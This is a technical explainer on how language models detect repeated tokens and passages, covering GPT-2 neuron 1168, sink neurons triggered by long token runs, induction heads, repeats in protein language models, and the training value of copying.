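The analysis calculated $p$ for all 3,072 neurons in the layer and kept those for which the overall size of $p$ across positions was above a threshold, which it describes as a crude way to find interesting neurons. For these neurons, $p$ is close to a straight line that crosses zero around position 500. For neuron 1168, the line slopes downwards, so earlier positions contribute more, and an earlier copy raises the neuron's input.

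Head 0.5 alone is not enough to detect repetition. Suppose the line falls by 0.01 per token and crosses zero at position 500. A new token at position 100 then gets +4.0 from the head, while a token at position 500 with an earlier copy at position 200 gets +1.5, the average of 0 and +3.0. A neuron that relied only on this head would be more active on the new token than on the repeated one.

The other heads prevent this. Most first-layer heads attend to roughly the previous 30 tokens, so the position signal they carry depends almost entirely on where the current token is. Head 0.11 spreads its attention over the whole text, and the position embedding also reaches the neuron directly. Together, these contributions increase with position and roughly cancel the decrease from head 0.5. After the first 200 tokens, the position input for a new token averages about −0.2, wherever the token is. The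 remaining differences in position input come mainly from earlier copies of the token.

### A token at position 500 with a copy at 200

Head 0.5 attends about equally to the two copies, so half its attention goes to position 500 and half to position 200. The analysis estimates that the neuron's input rises by about 1.0 for every 100 tokens of average distance to the copies. With equal weights, the position input is therefore

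$$-0.2 + 0.01\,\bar{D}, \qquad \bar{D} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(n - i_k)$$

This average includes the current token, at a distance of zero. The distances are 300 and 0, so $\bar{D}$ is 150, the rise is 1.5, and the position input is 1.3. Averaging over only the earlier copies would give a distance of 300 and a rise of 3.0, twice the correct figure. Likewise, a single earlier copy adds 0.5 if it is 100 tokens back and 1.0 if it is 200 tokens back.

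The same formula gives the position input for other arrangements of copies, all for a token at position 500.

| Positions of earlier copies | Average distance | Position input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.2 |
| 490 | 5 | −0.15 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 150 | 1.3 |
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 200 | 1.8 |
| Every tenth position from 10 to 490 | 245 | 2.25 |

These are contributions to the neuron's input before the activation function, not complete activations. A single copy must be more than 40 tokens back to outweigh the −0.2. A test that used two adjacent blocks of 40 random tokens would therefore probably miss neuron 1168, even if it responds clearly to repeats at longer range.

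### Why the neuron responds to some repeated words and not others

The neuron's top examples on Neuronpedia partly fit this picture. It tends to be active on words that recur occasionally, such as a key term that might appear once a paragraph. It is not active on very common words because, according to the analysis, their copies are too close together.

That explanation works for a word that occurs several times close together and nowhere else. If a name appears at positions 480, 490 and 500, the average distance is only 10, and the position input stays below zero.

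The formula doesn't work for a common word that occurs throughout the text. The last two rows of the table compare a word that recurs every 100 tokens with one that recurs every 10. The frequent word has the larger average distance because head 0.5 attends to all its copies, not just the nearest. The formula therefore predicts more activity on "and" than on a key term, which is the opposite of the pattern in the examples. A gradual decline in attention with distance doesn't fix this, since it reduces the average for both words.

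Something outside the formula must keep the neuron inactive on common words. It may be head 0.5's unusual treatment of tokens like "and", or the token embeddings, which the derivation ignores and which could lower the neuron's input on particular words. An experiment could separate these effects from that of spacing by placing the same uncommon word every 10 tokens in one text and every 100 in another. If the formula is right, the neuron should be active near the end of both texts.

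### What the derivation leaves out

The biggest simplification is that the derivation treats the number LayerNorm divides by as fixed. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm to rescale the residual stream before each attention part and each MLP, and that number depends on the whole vector. The token part and the position part therefore don't add exactly as they do above.

This is a reasonable approximation after the first 100 positions. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, shows that from there on the length of $P[i]$ varies only moderately in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The token and position embeddings are also almost at right angles to each other. If $C$ is the typical length of a position embedding, then

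$$\left|E[t] + P[i]\right| \approx \sqrt{\left|E[t]\right|^2 + C^2}$$

The right-hand side depends on the token but not on its position. All copies of a word therefore get nearly the same rescaling, and their position signals can be averaged without much distortion. Different words still get different rescaling, so 1.0 per 100 tokens can't be exactly right for every word. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that the scale factor in the first attention layer stays between 0.15 and 0.175, a spread of about 8% either side of the middle. The LessWrong analysis relies on the observation that the MLP's scale factor stays around 1.2.

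Leaving out the token embeddings is riskier, because they might make the neuron respond strongly to certain words even on their first occurrence, and the position formula would not show this. The evidence from running the model is also limited to the top examples and a Bible passage, on which the analysis measured each head's contribution. No test moved one copy of a word to different distances while keeping everything else the same.

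The analysis also doesn't establish what the neuron is for. It suggests that later layers could use such neurons for induction, but it includes no test of whether they use neuron 1168 at all.

Mean ablation, a common way of tracing a neuron's inputs, would give an incomplete account of this mechanism. Researchers replace a head's output with its average over many texts and see whether the neuron's activation changes. If they take the average at the same position in each text, the replacement barely changes the position signals from the other heads, because those signals depend mainly on position. The method would therefore identify head 0.5, and perhaps head 0.1, as the main source of the neuron's input, but miss the heads that keep the neuron inactive on new tokens near the start of a text.

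Neuron 1168 is also a poor measure of distance. An average of 100 could come from one copy 200 tokens back or from many copies spread over the same stretch. GPT-2 appears to have a more precise method for short distances, and *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a simplified version that uses pairs of neurons that become active around the same position. The difference between the current position and the copy's position slightly raises one neuron's activation and lowers the other's. Subtracting one activation from the other leaves a signal proportional to the distance and cancels any noise that affects both. Head 0.1 picks out nearby copies, so it may provide the input. The simplified version can fail where one pair takes over from the next.

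### When the whole text is one repeated token

Many newer models, including the Llama family, would not get this position signal from their first attention layer. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which affect how much attention a head gives to each position but don't add anything to the residual stream. If the text is "poem poem poem poem", every position starts with the same vector, and a head computes the same vector $v$ from each. Its attention weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, so the average is

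$$\sum_j \alpha_j v = v$$

whatever the weights are. After the first attention layer, the last "poem" therefore has the same representation as a "poem" that stands alone at the start of a text. In GPT-2 the vectors would differ by their position embeddings, which is the difference that neuron 1168 responds to.

Real texts usually have something before the run, such as an instruction to repeat the word. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* proves that this earlier text matters less as the run gets longer. The proof covers models whose position encoding acts only on attention scores and stays within fixed limits. In these models, no earlier token can keep a large share of the attention once there are enough copies of "poem". If all scores were equal, five words of instruction before 500 copies would get about 1% of the attention. As the number of copies grows,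 the model's representation of the last token approaches its representation of that token alone.

The researchers checked this in Llama 2 by comparing a single token with the same token repeated up to 500 times after a short prefix. They used the tokens "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". The first attention layer's outputs for the single token and the repeated token grew clearly closer as the number of repetitions increased.

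This matters because later layers give the first token of a text disproportionate attention, which makes it an attention sink. One explanation is that heads have to put their attention somewhere when no other token is useful. The model therefore has to recognise the first token, but Llama 2 has no position vector in its residual stream to identify it.

Llama 2 uses causal attention to detect the first token. Heads in its first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token can only attend to itself because nothing precedes it, so its attention output is recognisably different from that of later tokens. In effect, the layer detects that a token has nothing different before it. A token in a long run of "poem" nearly meets this condition, because the tokens before it are all "poem" too.

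A few MLP neurons, which the researchers call sink neurons, then turn this signal into an attention sink. To find them, the researchers ranked neurons by the size of the vector each one added at the start-of-text marker. They then set the outputs of the top candidates to zero and kept those whose removal made the residual stream much smaller at that marker and at repeated tokens. Layers in the table are numbered from zero.

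| Model | Layer | Sink neurons | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 2 | 7003 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | 4,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1 | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 |

When these neurons activate on a run of one repeated word, later layers attend to the repeated tokens as if each were the start of the text. The model then stops repeating the word and produces unrelated text.

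Sink neurons technically meet the definition of a repetition-detecting neuron, since more copies of a token make them more active. But they respond this way because the model fails to distinguish a long run of one token from the start of a text, and they are also active on the first token of ordinary text, before anything has been repeated. Repetition activates them only after hundreds or thousands of identical tokens in a row, so a sentence quoted in a forum thread is not enough. Someone who tested neurons only on long runs could easily mistake them for general repetition detectors.

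The effect also appears outside these four models. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) compared natural text with repeated tokens in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. In natural text, the sink token stands out because the values in its vector vary much less than those in other tokens' vectors. When tokens repeat, the vectors' statistics become nearly the same at every position, and each position resembles a sink.

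The role of the first layer is less settled. The account of heads that attend to other tokens describes Llama 2 and may not apply to the other models. Even in Llama 2, some tokens never create a sink when repeated, including "Another", "bit" and "dust". *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested the idea another way, by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B, doing this in the first layer alone was nearly as effective as doing it in every layer. The first-layer change alone had a partial effect in Llama 3.2 3B and hardly any in Llama 2 7B or Qwen2 7B.

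The Llama 2 result does not fit easily with the explanation above, in which the first layer marks the token. The two could still be compatible. The sink neurons come after the attention in the second layer, which may mix in other tokens and weaken the mark before it reaches them. This would not happen in a long run of one repeated token, because the other tokens are identical.

### Searching for neurons in the weights

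The search that led to neuron 1168 started from weights instead of top examples. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* applies a related idea on a larger scale in GPT-2 small, but uses heads that summarise the surrounding text. These are heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10, which all spread their attention over many earlier tokens.

The difficulty with using weights alone is that a head's attention to one token depends on all the others. The head gives each token a score and divides it by the total for the text, and the total isn't in the weights. For these six heads, though, the total is fairly stable, because it averages over so many tokens. Gibson measured it once on an ordinary passage, the calibration text, and reused it. With the total fixed, the heads' contribution to neuron $j$ from the earlier tokens $x_i$ is:

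$$\text{input}_j \approx \sum_i \text{pos}_i \; c_j(x_i)$$

Here $\text{pos}_i$ is the weight for the token's position, and $c_j(x_i)$ is how much that token raises or lowers the neuron's input. To keep the calculation simple, Gibson fixed the current token as "the", halfway through the context window. He then kept neurons for which at least 20 vocabulary tokens had a large effect, setting the threshold low enough that at least 100 neurons passed.

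For example, "favour", "BBC" and "whilst" raise the input of neuron 704, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method found this neuron even though it was never active on the calibration text.

The weights of neuron 704 show that it responds to many signs of British text, including "£". Its top examples give a very different impression because they are mainly price lists full of "£" signs. An automatic label describes the neuron in terms of countries and financial amounts.

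On 1,000 random web texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones and left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The estimates are worse for texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. The estimates for a neuron that responds to religious writing were consistently too low on the Bible.

This search leaves out heads 0.1 and 0.5, the two that attend almost entirely to copies, so it is not designed to find neurons like 1168. The calibration trick would also be hard to apply to those heads, because their totals depend on how often the current token has occurred in the particular text. The derivation for neuron 1168 avoids this problem by assuming that head 0.5 divides its attention equally among the copies.

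Both approaches rely on GPT-2's position embeddings. With RoPE, a head's preference for one token over another can change with position. In principle, the same head could attend to copies at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. Gibson could not rule out something like this in preliminary work on the Pythia models.

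## How does detecting a repeated passage differ from detecting a repeated word?

Neuron 1168 is long-range in the sense that it can become active on a name that last occurred 300 tokens earlier, but it needs only one matching token. A neuron that tracked a fifty-word quotation pasted directly below the original would be long-range in a different sense, because it would need many matching tokens in the right order, though they could be close by.

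"Short-range" and "long-range" blur together four quantities that can vary separately:

- Match length is how many tokens in a row agree with the earlier copy.
- Repeat distance is the number of tokens between the two copies.
- The number of copies is how often the word or passage has already occurred.
- Exactness is the share of tokens in the later copy that agree with their counterparts in the earlier one.

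The figures in this table are rough, but they show how freely the four combine.

| Text | Match length | Repeat distance | Earlier copies | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surname that returns after three pages | 1 or 2 | 1,500 | 1 | Full |
| "the" in an ordinary paragraph | 1 | 10 | Dozens | Full |
| A reply that quotes the post above it | 12 | 0 | 1 | Full |
| The last chorus of a song | 40 | 100 | 3 | Full |
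| A paraphrase of an earlier paragraph | Short runs of 1 to 4 | 200 | 1 | Partial |

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) showed that, in a training corpus, the more times a word has already occurred in a text, the more likely it is to come next. A model that keeps even a rough count of earlier occurrences will therefore predict better, even when the text isn't copying an earlier passage. If "lake" has occurred nine times in a forum thread, the most likely reason is that the thread is about a lake, not that it repeats a passage.

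### Why a long match is such good evidence of copying

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Before looking at any matches, put the probability that the writer is copying a particular earlier passage at 1%. If the writer is copying, each token agrees with the earlier passage 98% of the time (the other 2% are typos and small edits). If not, it agrees by coincidence 5% of the time. Each match multiplies the odds of copying by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, so after $n$ matches

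$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 19.6^{\,n}$$

| Matches in a row | Odds of copying | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 76 | 99% |

In the forum example, copying is unlikely when only "The" matches, probable when "The bus" matches, and nearly certain when "The bus to" matches. None of the other three quantities builds up evidence in this way. A word can recur by coincidence at any distance, and many earlier copies usually mean that the word is common. Exactness can be measured only after the two passages are lined up, which requires a match.

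The 5% chance of a coincidental match is an average, and common words match by coincidence much more often than rare ones. At 30% per token, it takes six matches in a row to pass a 90% probability that the passage is a repeat. At 0.1%, which might be fair for an unusual surname, one match is enough. A good detector would therefore give more weight to rarer matching tokens, and for this reason alone two detectors could switch on at different match lengths in the same quotation.

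The calculation also assumes that a writer who is copying never stops, a flaw that matters for neurons. After the twelve matching words of the forum quotation, it would take nine mismatches in a row to bring the probability of copying below 50%. The reply, "Does it run on Sunday?", has only five words, so the probability would still be above 50% when the reply ends. Allowing a 2% chance that the copy ends before each word fixes this and changes the figures in the table by less than a percentage point. During a long quotation, one mismatch now lowers the probability to about 50%, and a second lowers it to about 2%. If the word after the first mismatch matches, the probability recovers to about 95%.

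An ideal detector of repeated passages stays active throughout the repeat, because the earlier copy helps predict every word of it. It stays active despite a typo, and switches off within a word or two after the repeat ends, when the earlier copy no longer helps predict what follows.

### How a neuron could add up the evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log(\text{odds}) = -4.60 + 2.98\,n$$

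This has the same form as the input to an MLP neuron, which is a sum of contributions plus a fixed offset. For example, three attention heads might check the current token and the two before it against the same earlier passage. Each head adds 2.98 to the neuron's input if its token matches, and the neuron's offset is −4.60. With ReLU, the neuron outputs 0 after one match, 1.36 after two and 4.33 after three. It stays at 4.33 for the rest of the quotation because there is no fourth head to add to the input.

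At "Does", two of the three heads still detect a match, so the activation falls to 1.36. At "it", only one does, so the activation is zero. A typo in the middle of the quotation would lower the activation to 1.36 for three tokens. So three heads and a threshold come close to the ideal detector, although no one has shown that a real neuron has these weights.

The difficult requirement is that all three heads match against the same earlier passage. If they were duplicate-token heads, each could find its token in a different place. The words of the quotation in shuffled order would then produce the same three signals, so the neuron would detect repeated words rather than a repeated passage. To prevent this, the attention of at least one head has to depend on word order.

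Attention can do this because it, too, turns sums into products. Suppose a head gives each earlier position $i$ a score proportional to $m_i$, the number of recent tokens that match the tokens leading up to that position. Its share of the attention is then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\beta m_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta m_k}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the head favours longer matches. With $\beta = 2.98$, each extra match multiplies a position's weight by 19.6, as in the illustration. If one position has a match and 300 others have none, it gets 6% of the attention for a match of one token, 56% for two and 96% for three. With 3,000 other positions, those shares fall to less than 1%, 11% and 72%. In a longer text, a match has to be longer to stand out.

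*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares induction circuits with an older way to predict text from its own history, which is to find earlier places where the last $k$ tokens were the same and count what came next. This method breaks down for large $k$ because exact matches are too rare and the count gives zero probability to any token that has not followed those $k$ tokens before. Classical language models dealt with this by blending in estimates from shorter matches. The paper shows that an induction circuit counts only exact matches when its attention weights are very large, but does something similar to the classical blending when they are of ordinary size. A neuron that took its input from such a circuit would therefore get a graded signal, in which a long exact match contributes the most but several short ones also contribute.

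### Heads that match more than one token

Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads using the pattern A B ... A, where only one token has to match. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extends the definition of an induction pattern to sequences of any length, in which the first $N-1$ tokens recur and the model predicts the $N$th. At least one head in GPT-2 small uses the extra tokens.

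That model has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) investigated why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and looked at the features most closely tied to each head. Head 5.1's features tended to be active when at least two tokens in a row matched.

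They then checked this without the autoencoders. Using sequences of random tokens, they varied how many tokens matched and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the earlier copy. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 of its attention after a single match. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 after one match and more than 0.7 after two or more. They also took real passages with a longer match and replaced one token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's average stayed at 0.43.

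The replacement is a particularly good control because it changes only the match length, keeping the current token, its earlier copy and the distance between them the same. With this change, head 5.1 almost stops responding. But "long" in the researchers' term "long-prefix induction" means two tokens or more. A head that needs two matching tokens would be active through most of a long quotation, but also on any recurring pair such as "of the".

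In the same work, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features with meanings like "the next token is 'board', by induction". They knew of no such features from sparse autoencoders trained on MLP layers, and suggested that induction features may be unique to attention. This is weak evidence against finding such behaviour in neurons. However, each of those features predicts a particular next token, which is different from what a neuron would do if it marked a passage as copied without predicting what comes next.

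In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) gave GPT-2 small 500 passages of real text, each 128 tokens long and followed immediately by a copy of itself. For every attention head and position, they predicted the head's output from the tokens in the context, ignoring their order, and measured how much the real output differed from this prediction. At the start of the second copy, the model's predictions of the text improved sharply and the average difference rose. The difference rose most in head 5.1.

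Because the baseline ignores order, this measure comes close to distinguishing a repeated passage from a collection of repeated words. The researchers also tested this distinction using the model's predictions. They gave GPT-2 twelve random tokens followed by a repeat of some of them, then shuffled the context. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 7.09, roughly equivalent to cutting the probability of the right token by a factor of 1,200. Shuffling random tokens that contained no repeat raised the loss by only 0.20.

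In ordinary prose, too, attention grows with match length. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) pools all of a model's heads and measures how much attention goes to the token just after an earlier match. That token gets more than twice as much attention when two tokens match as when only one does, and more still when three match. Nearly every head that responds strongly to one matching token responds more to longer matches, and some respond ten times as strongly to two tokens as to one. Still, classic induction attention makes up less than 2% of all attention on prose.

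The extra tokens are especially useful when a word has several earlier copies. For example, "chess" is the natural next word after "Ana will play chess or tennis for fun, or golf or chess professionally. She will play chess or tennis or golf or", where it has already occurred three times. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) used sentences like this to examine nine heads in Llama 2 7B that matter for repeating text. The heads attended strongly to the copy that came after the same words in the same order, here the "chess" after "golf or". When the first sentence had the pair the other way round ("chess or golf"), they attended to that "chess" much less. They showed no such attention in a control sentence that only listed the words, with one mentioned twice.

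The heads may use more information than the tokens themselves. In a separate experiment, Boguraev and colleagues took the model's internal representation of one copy of a repeated word and inserted it at an ambiguous later copy. The model's predictions shifted towards the context the representation came from. So by the middle layers, two copies of "chess" have different vectors. A neuron in those layers could respond to a repeated word in a familiar context even if it received no signal about match length.

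### Copying the words and copying the meaning

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models copy text by two routes at once, using two sets of attention heads that differ in how exactly they copy. One route copies a token at a time, and the other copies a whole word or name at a time. They borrow the idea from research on reading. Some patients with brain injuries can no longer sound out letters but can still access meanings, and one read the word "canary" as "parrot".

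To find heads that carry whole words, the researchers used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put one of these words after a run of random tokens and then repeated the run. Just before the word was due to reappear, they copied each head's output into a version of the text without the repeat. If this raised the probability of "ax", which was still two tokens away, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find token-level heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next token.

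The rankings of token heads and concept heads hardly overlap. Token heads attend to the next token of the earlier copy, and concept heads attend to the last token of the next word, where models tend to gather a word's meaning. No head raised the probability of random tokens two steps ahead by much. The largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so single heads do not seem to copy arbitrary strings several tokens at a time.

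Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads in each ranking by replacing their outputs with averages, and gave the models lists of words to copy or transform.

| Task in Llama 2 7B | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Works |
| Copy English words | Works | Works |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Works | Gets worse |

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B no longer copied a sentence by Nabokov word for word but paraphrased it, writing "many times" where the original had "in many cases". Llama 3 8B, given a short Python loop to copy, rewrote it as an equivalent single line. The results were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

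A neuron's response to inexact copies should therefore depend on which heads it reads from. If it reads from token heads, it should stop responding at every changed word in a paraphrase. If it reads from concept heads, it may stay active through a paraphrase or even a translation. This is one possible reason the repetition probe in Pythia responded to speeches rewritten with synonyms.

### Exact and approximate repeats in proteins

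*Induction Meets Biology*, the most detailed study of neurons and repeated passages, examines how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, handle repeated segments of proteins. Evolution often duplicates a segment, and the copies then diverge. Each test sequence has exactly two copies of a segment. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to fill it in.

Two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, predicted a hidden amino acid within a repeat in three sets of sequences: random ones with an identical segment of 10 to 30 amino acids inserted twice, natural proteins with identical repeats, and natural proteins with approximate repeats, in which up to half of the amino acids differed. In the approximate set, the hidden amino acid was always the same in both copies but next to one that differed. ESM-3 got 99.8%, 99.0% and 79.0% right on the three sets, and ESM-C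 did about as well.

Length turned out to make up for lost exactness. The table gives ESM-3's accuracy on approximate repeats.

| Amino acids that differ | Length 1–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 25–50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

The contribution of the induction heads follows the same pattern. The researchers estimated this contribution as they gradually altered one of two identical copies. It dropped sharply once 30–40% of the amino acids differed in segments of length 10, about 70% in segments of length 20, and 75–80% in segments of length 30. Insertions and deletions were much harder for the models than substitutions. Accuracy on these was only 43% for ESM-3 and 48% for ESM-C.

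The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP blocks that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. In ESM-3, this took about 14% of the components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. The set for approximate repeats also handled exact repeats, but the sets for exact repeats did not fully handle approximate ones. So the model uses one mechanism for both kinds of repeat, with some extra components for approximate ones.

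Most MLP blocks belonged to this set, but few of their neurons mattered. Keeping the top 3% of neurons in each of these layers recovered most of the set's performance in ESM-3, and ESM-C needed about 7%. These neurons all matter for filling in a repeat, but many respond to something other than repetition. The researchers matched each neuron to the concept its activation tracked best. Individual amino acids were the most common match, followed by groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. In the middle and later layers, a substantial fraction of the neurons best matched "tokens within repeated regions". These repeat-matching neurons appear in about the same layers as the induction heads.

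Neuron 2224 in layer 24 of ESM-C distinguishes tokens inside a repeat from tokens outside it. Given a random token of each kind, its activation ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Neuron 2850 in layer 38 of ESM-3 is more specific. It activates on the token the model has to retrieve, which is the hidden amino acid's counterpart in the other copy of the repeat.

These neurons in protein models probably don't detect single repeated tokens. There are only 20 standard amino acids, so in a chain of 200 nearly every token has occurred before, both inside and outside the repeat, and a neuron that detected repeated tokens would be active almost everywhere. The neurons must be using longer matches or some other property that is common in repeated regions of natural proteins. The matching did not vary match length, so it can't show whether the neurons' activations increase with match length.

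The repeat neurons do more than switch copying on. In several layers their average estimated effect was negative, meaning that their activity made the right amino acid less likely, while the induction heads in those layers had the opposite effect.

Some of this probably carries over to text. Language models have induction heads too, and researchers have found repetition neurons in similar layers, though they selected those neurons using loops rather than quotations. The trade-off between length and exactness should hold in any medium, because a long match is unlikely to occur by chance even if it is inexact. For example, a long quotation is still easy to recognize after a few edits.

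Other parts of the protein study transfer less well to text. The protein models can use what comes after the gap as well as what comes before it. Their neurons for interchangeable amino acids reflect substitutions that are common in evolution, and the nearest equivalent in text might be the concept heads. The proteins were at most 400 amino acids long and had exactly two copies of the repeat, so the study didn't test distances in the thousands. People who quote text often cut words out, the type of change the protein models handled worst.

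### A grid that would tell the neurons apart

Separating the effects of match length and repeat distance requires a test that varies both. A reasonable test would use match lengths of 1, 5, 20 and 100 tokens and distances of 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens, with one earlier copy of the matched text in each of the twelve combinations. Researchers would record a neuron's activation at the last token of the match. The largest distance exceeds GPT-2's context window, so testing it would require a newer model.

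Each type of neuron should leave its own pattern.

| The neuron responds to | Activation as the match gets longer | Activation as the distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| Any repeated word | High from length 1, then level | Level |
| A repeated word far back, like neuron 1168 | Roughly level | Rises |
| A match of a few tokens | Near zero at 1, high from 5, then level | Level |
| A long repeated passage | Still rising between 20 and 100 | Level |
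| A passage repeated nearby | Rises | Falls |
| A loop | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |

A longer copy in such a grid also puts each token farther from its counterpart, even when the gap between the original and the copy is the same. With a gap of 20 tokens, each token in a 100-token copy is 120 positions from its counterpart, while a single repeated token is 21 positions away. A neuron like 1168 could respond to this difference in distance and appear to track match length. The difference hardly matters when the gap is 2,000 tokens, so that is the best gap for comparing lengths.

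At 200 and 2,000 tokens, researchers can also end every text with the same 100-token passage and change only how much of it occurs earlier in the right order. The rest of its words can occur earlier in shuffled order. Every word in the final passage is then a repeat in every condition, so a neuron whose activation rises with match length must be responding to order.

Adding a second, third and fourth copy of the passage would show whether a neuron that is inactive in the main grid activates only when the text repeats several times. Replacing 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in the later copy would show how much a neuron depends on an exact match. Recording activations on the first ten tokens after the copy ends would show whether a neuron stays active into the reply, in which case it is responding to something other than the match.

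A neuron that responds to the model's certainty could still look like a passage detector, but the two should respond differently when earlier copies of a passage end differently. For example, one earlier post might say "The bus to the lake leaves at nine" and another "The bus to the lake leaves at ten". When a third copy reaches "at", the match length is seven, but the next word is uncertain. A passage detector should be active there, and a certainty neuron should not.

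No known published study has run a test like this on an MLP neuron from a text model using ordinary paragraphs. The experiments on GPT-2's head 5.1 come closest. One used matches of a few tokens and the other used 128-token passages, but both measured attention heads. The 128-token experiment would be easy to rerun while also recording the MLP neurons, and neuron 7 in layer 6 is an obvious one to start with.

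## Why would quoted threads, email chains and news quotes make such neurons useful?

Training adjusts a language model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. When a text quotes an earlier part of itself, a model that recognizes the quotation can easily predict most of it from the earlier copy. Repetition-detecting neurons may form because they help with these predictions.

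No known source proposes this explanation for neurons. It is inferred from work on attention heads, where similar ideas are common. For instance, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) begin *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by noting that many sequences recur within a document, such as "the Dursleys" in Harry Potter or "public static void" in Java code. The evidence is much better for the broad version of the hypothesis, in which any kind of repetition can produce the neurons, than for the narrow version, in which quoted threads, email chains and news quotes matter most.

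### Where the copies come from

Forum software often repeats a quoted post inside the reply. If five people quote the same post, the page contains it six times.

Email chains repeat text when a training document joins several emails from the same thread, as a mailing-list archive might. Suppose Ana writes "Can we move Thursday's call to ten?" and Ben answers "Ten is fine", with Ana's message pasted below his. Carla then replies to Ben, and her email includes both earlier messages. Her email contains each message only once, so a model that reads it alone has no repeat to detect. If a thread has four messages of 100 words each and every reply includes all the earlier ones, the four emails together contain 1,000 words, of which 600 are copies.

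A news page can repeat text in a pull quote, which is a sentence from the article that also appears in large type. An article might quote a caretaker as saying "We found the key inside the piano" and show the same words in a box. When software extracts the page's text, both copies end up in one sequence. If the box comes first, the neuron should be active on the sentence in the article, since that is the second copy. An article that quotes a speech only once has no repeat, even if the speech is famous.

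Other kinds of text repeat themselves too, and they would reward the same neurons.

| Source | What recurs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Website boilerplate | Menus, sharing buttons, legal notices | Usually nothing |
| Code | Function headers, variable names, pasted blocks | A name or a number |
| XML and other markup | Tags and field names | The content between them |
| Song lyrics | The chorus | Perhaps a word in the last chorus |

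### What recognizing a copy is worth

A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. Suppose an ordinary token costs 3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 5%, and a copied token costs 0.1 nats, or about 90%. A quotation of 100 tokens then saves

$$100 \times (3 - 0.1) = 290 \text{ nats}$$

If the model needs three tokens to recognize the quotation, the saving falls to about 281 nats. If 1% of all training tokens are copies of this kind, the average loss falls by $0.01 \times 2.9 = 0.029$ nats per token.

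An experiment by Şahin and colleagues gives a sense of how large 0.029 is. They trained billion-parameter models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. One was trained with HAPAX, a method that removes the reward for copying. The model still receives all the text, but HAPAX omits the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens from earlier in the context. This applied to 31.7% of tokens. A comparison run omitted the loss at the same number of randomly chosen positions.

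| Training | Validation loss after 5,000 steps | Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| Random positions ignored | 2.70 | 93.5% |
| Copyable positions ignored (HAPAX) | 3.76 | 13.3% |

Ignoring nearly a third of the positions at random raised the loss by 0.03 nats, about as much as copying lowered it in the illustration. A gain of that size is small but well worth having.

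The gap of 1.06 nats between HAPAX and the random run is far larger, but it overstates the value of copying. If all of it came from the 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX excludes from the loss, those tokens would account for about 3.3 nats each on average. That is more than the 2.9 in the illustration, even though many of the tokens complete easy pairs like "of the". The HAPAX model probably also learned to avoid copying, because the tokens it was scored on never completed an earlier pair, so training rewarded it for giving copies a low probability. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token after an earlier match, six made that token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

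More direct evidence also suggests that copying accounts for much of what models gain from context. Olsson and colleagues noted that tokens late in a context are easier to predict than early ones. Şahin and colleagues measured this advantage as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and found that it increased suddenly early in the normal model's training. When they left out samples in which copying could predict either token, the increase disappeared.

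### Why heads may not be enough

These gains explain why a model should learn to copy, but induction heads can copy without any neurons. A neuron that detects repeated text is useful only if it improves on what the heads already achieve.

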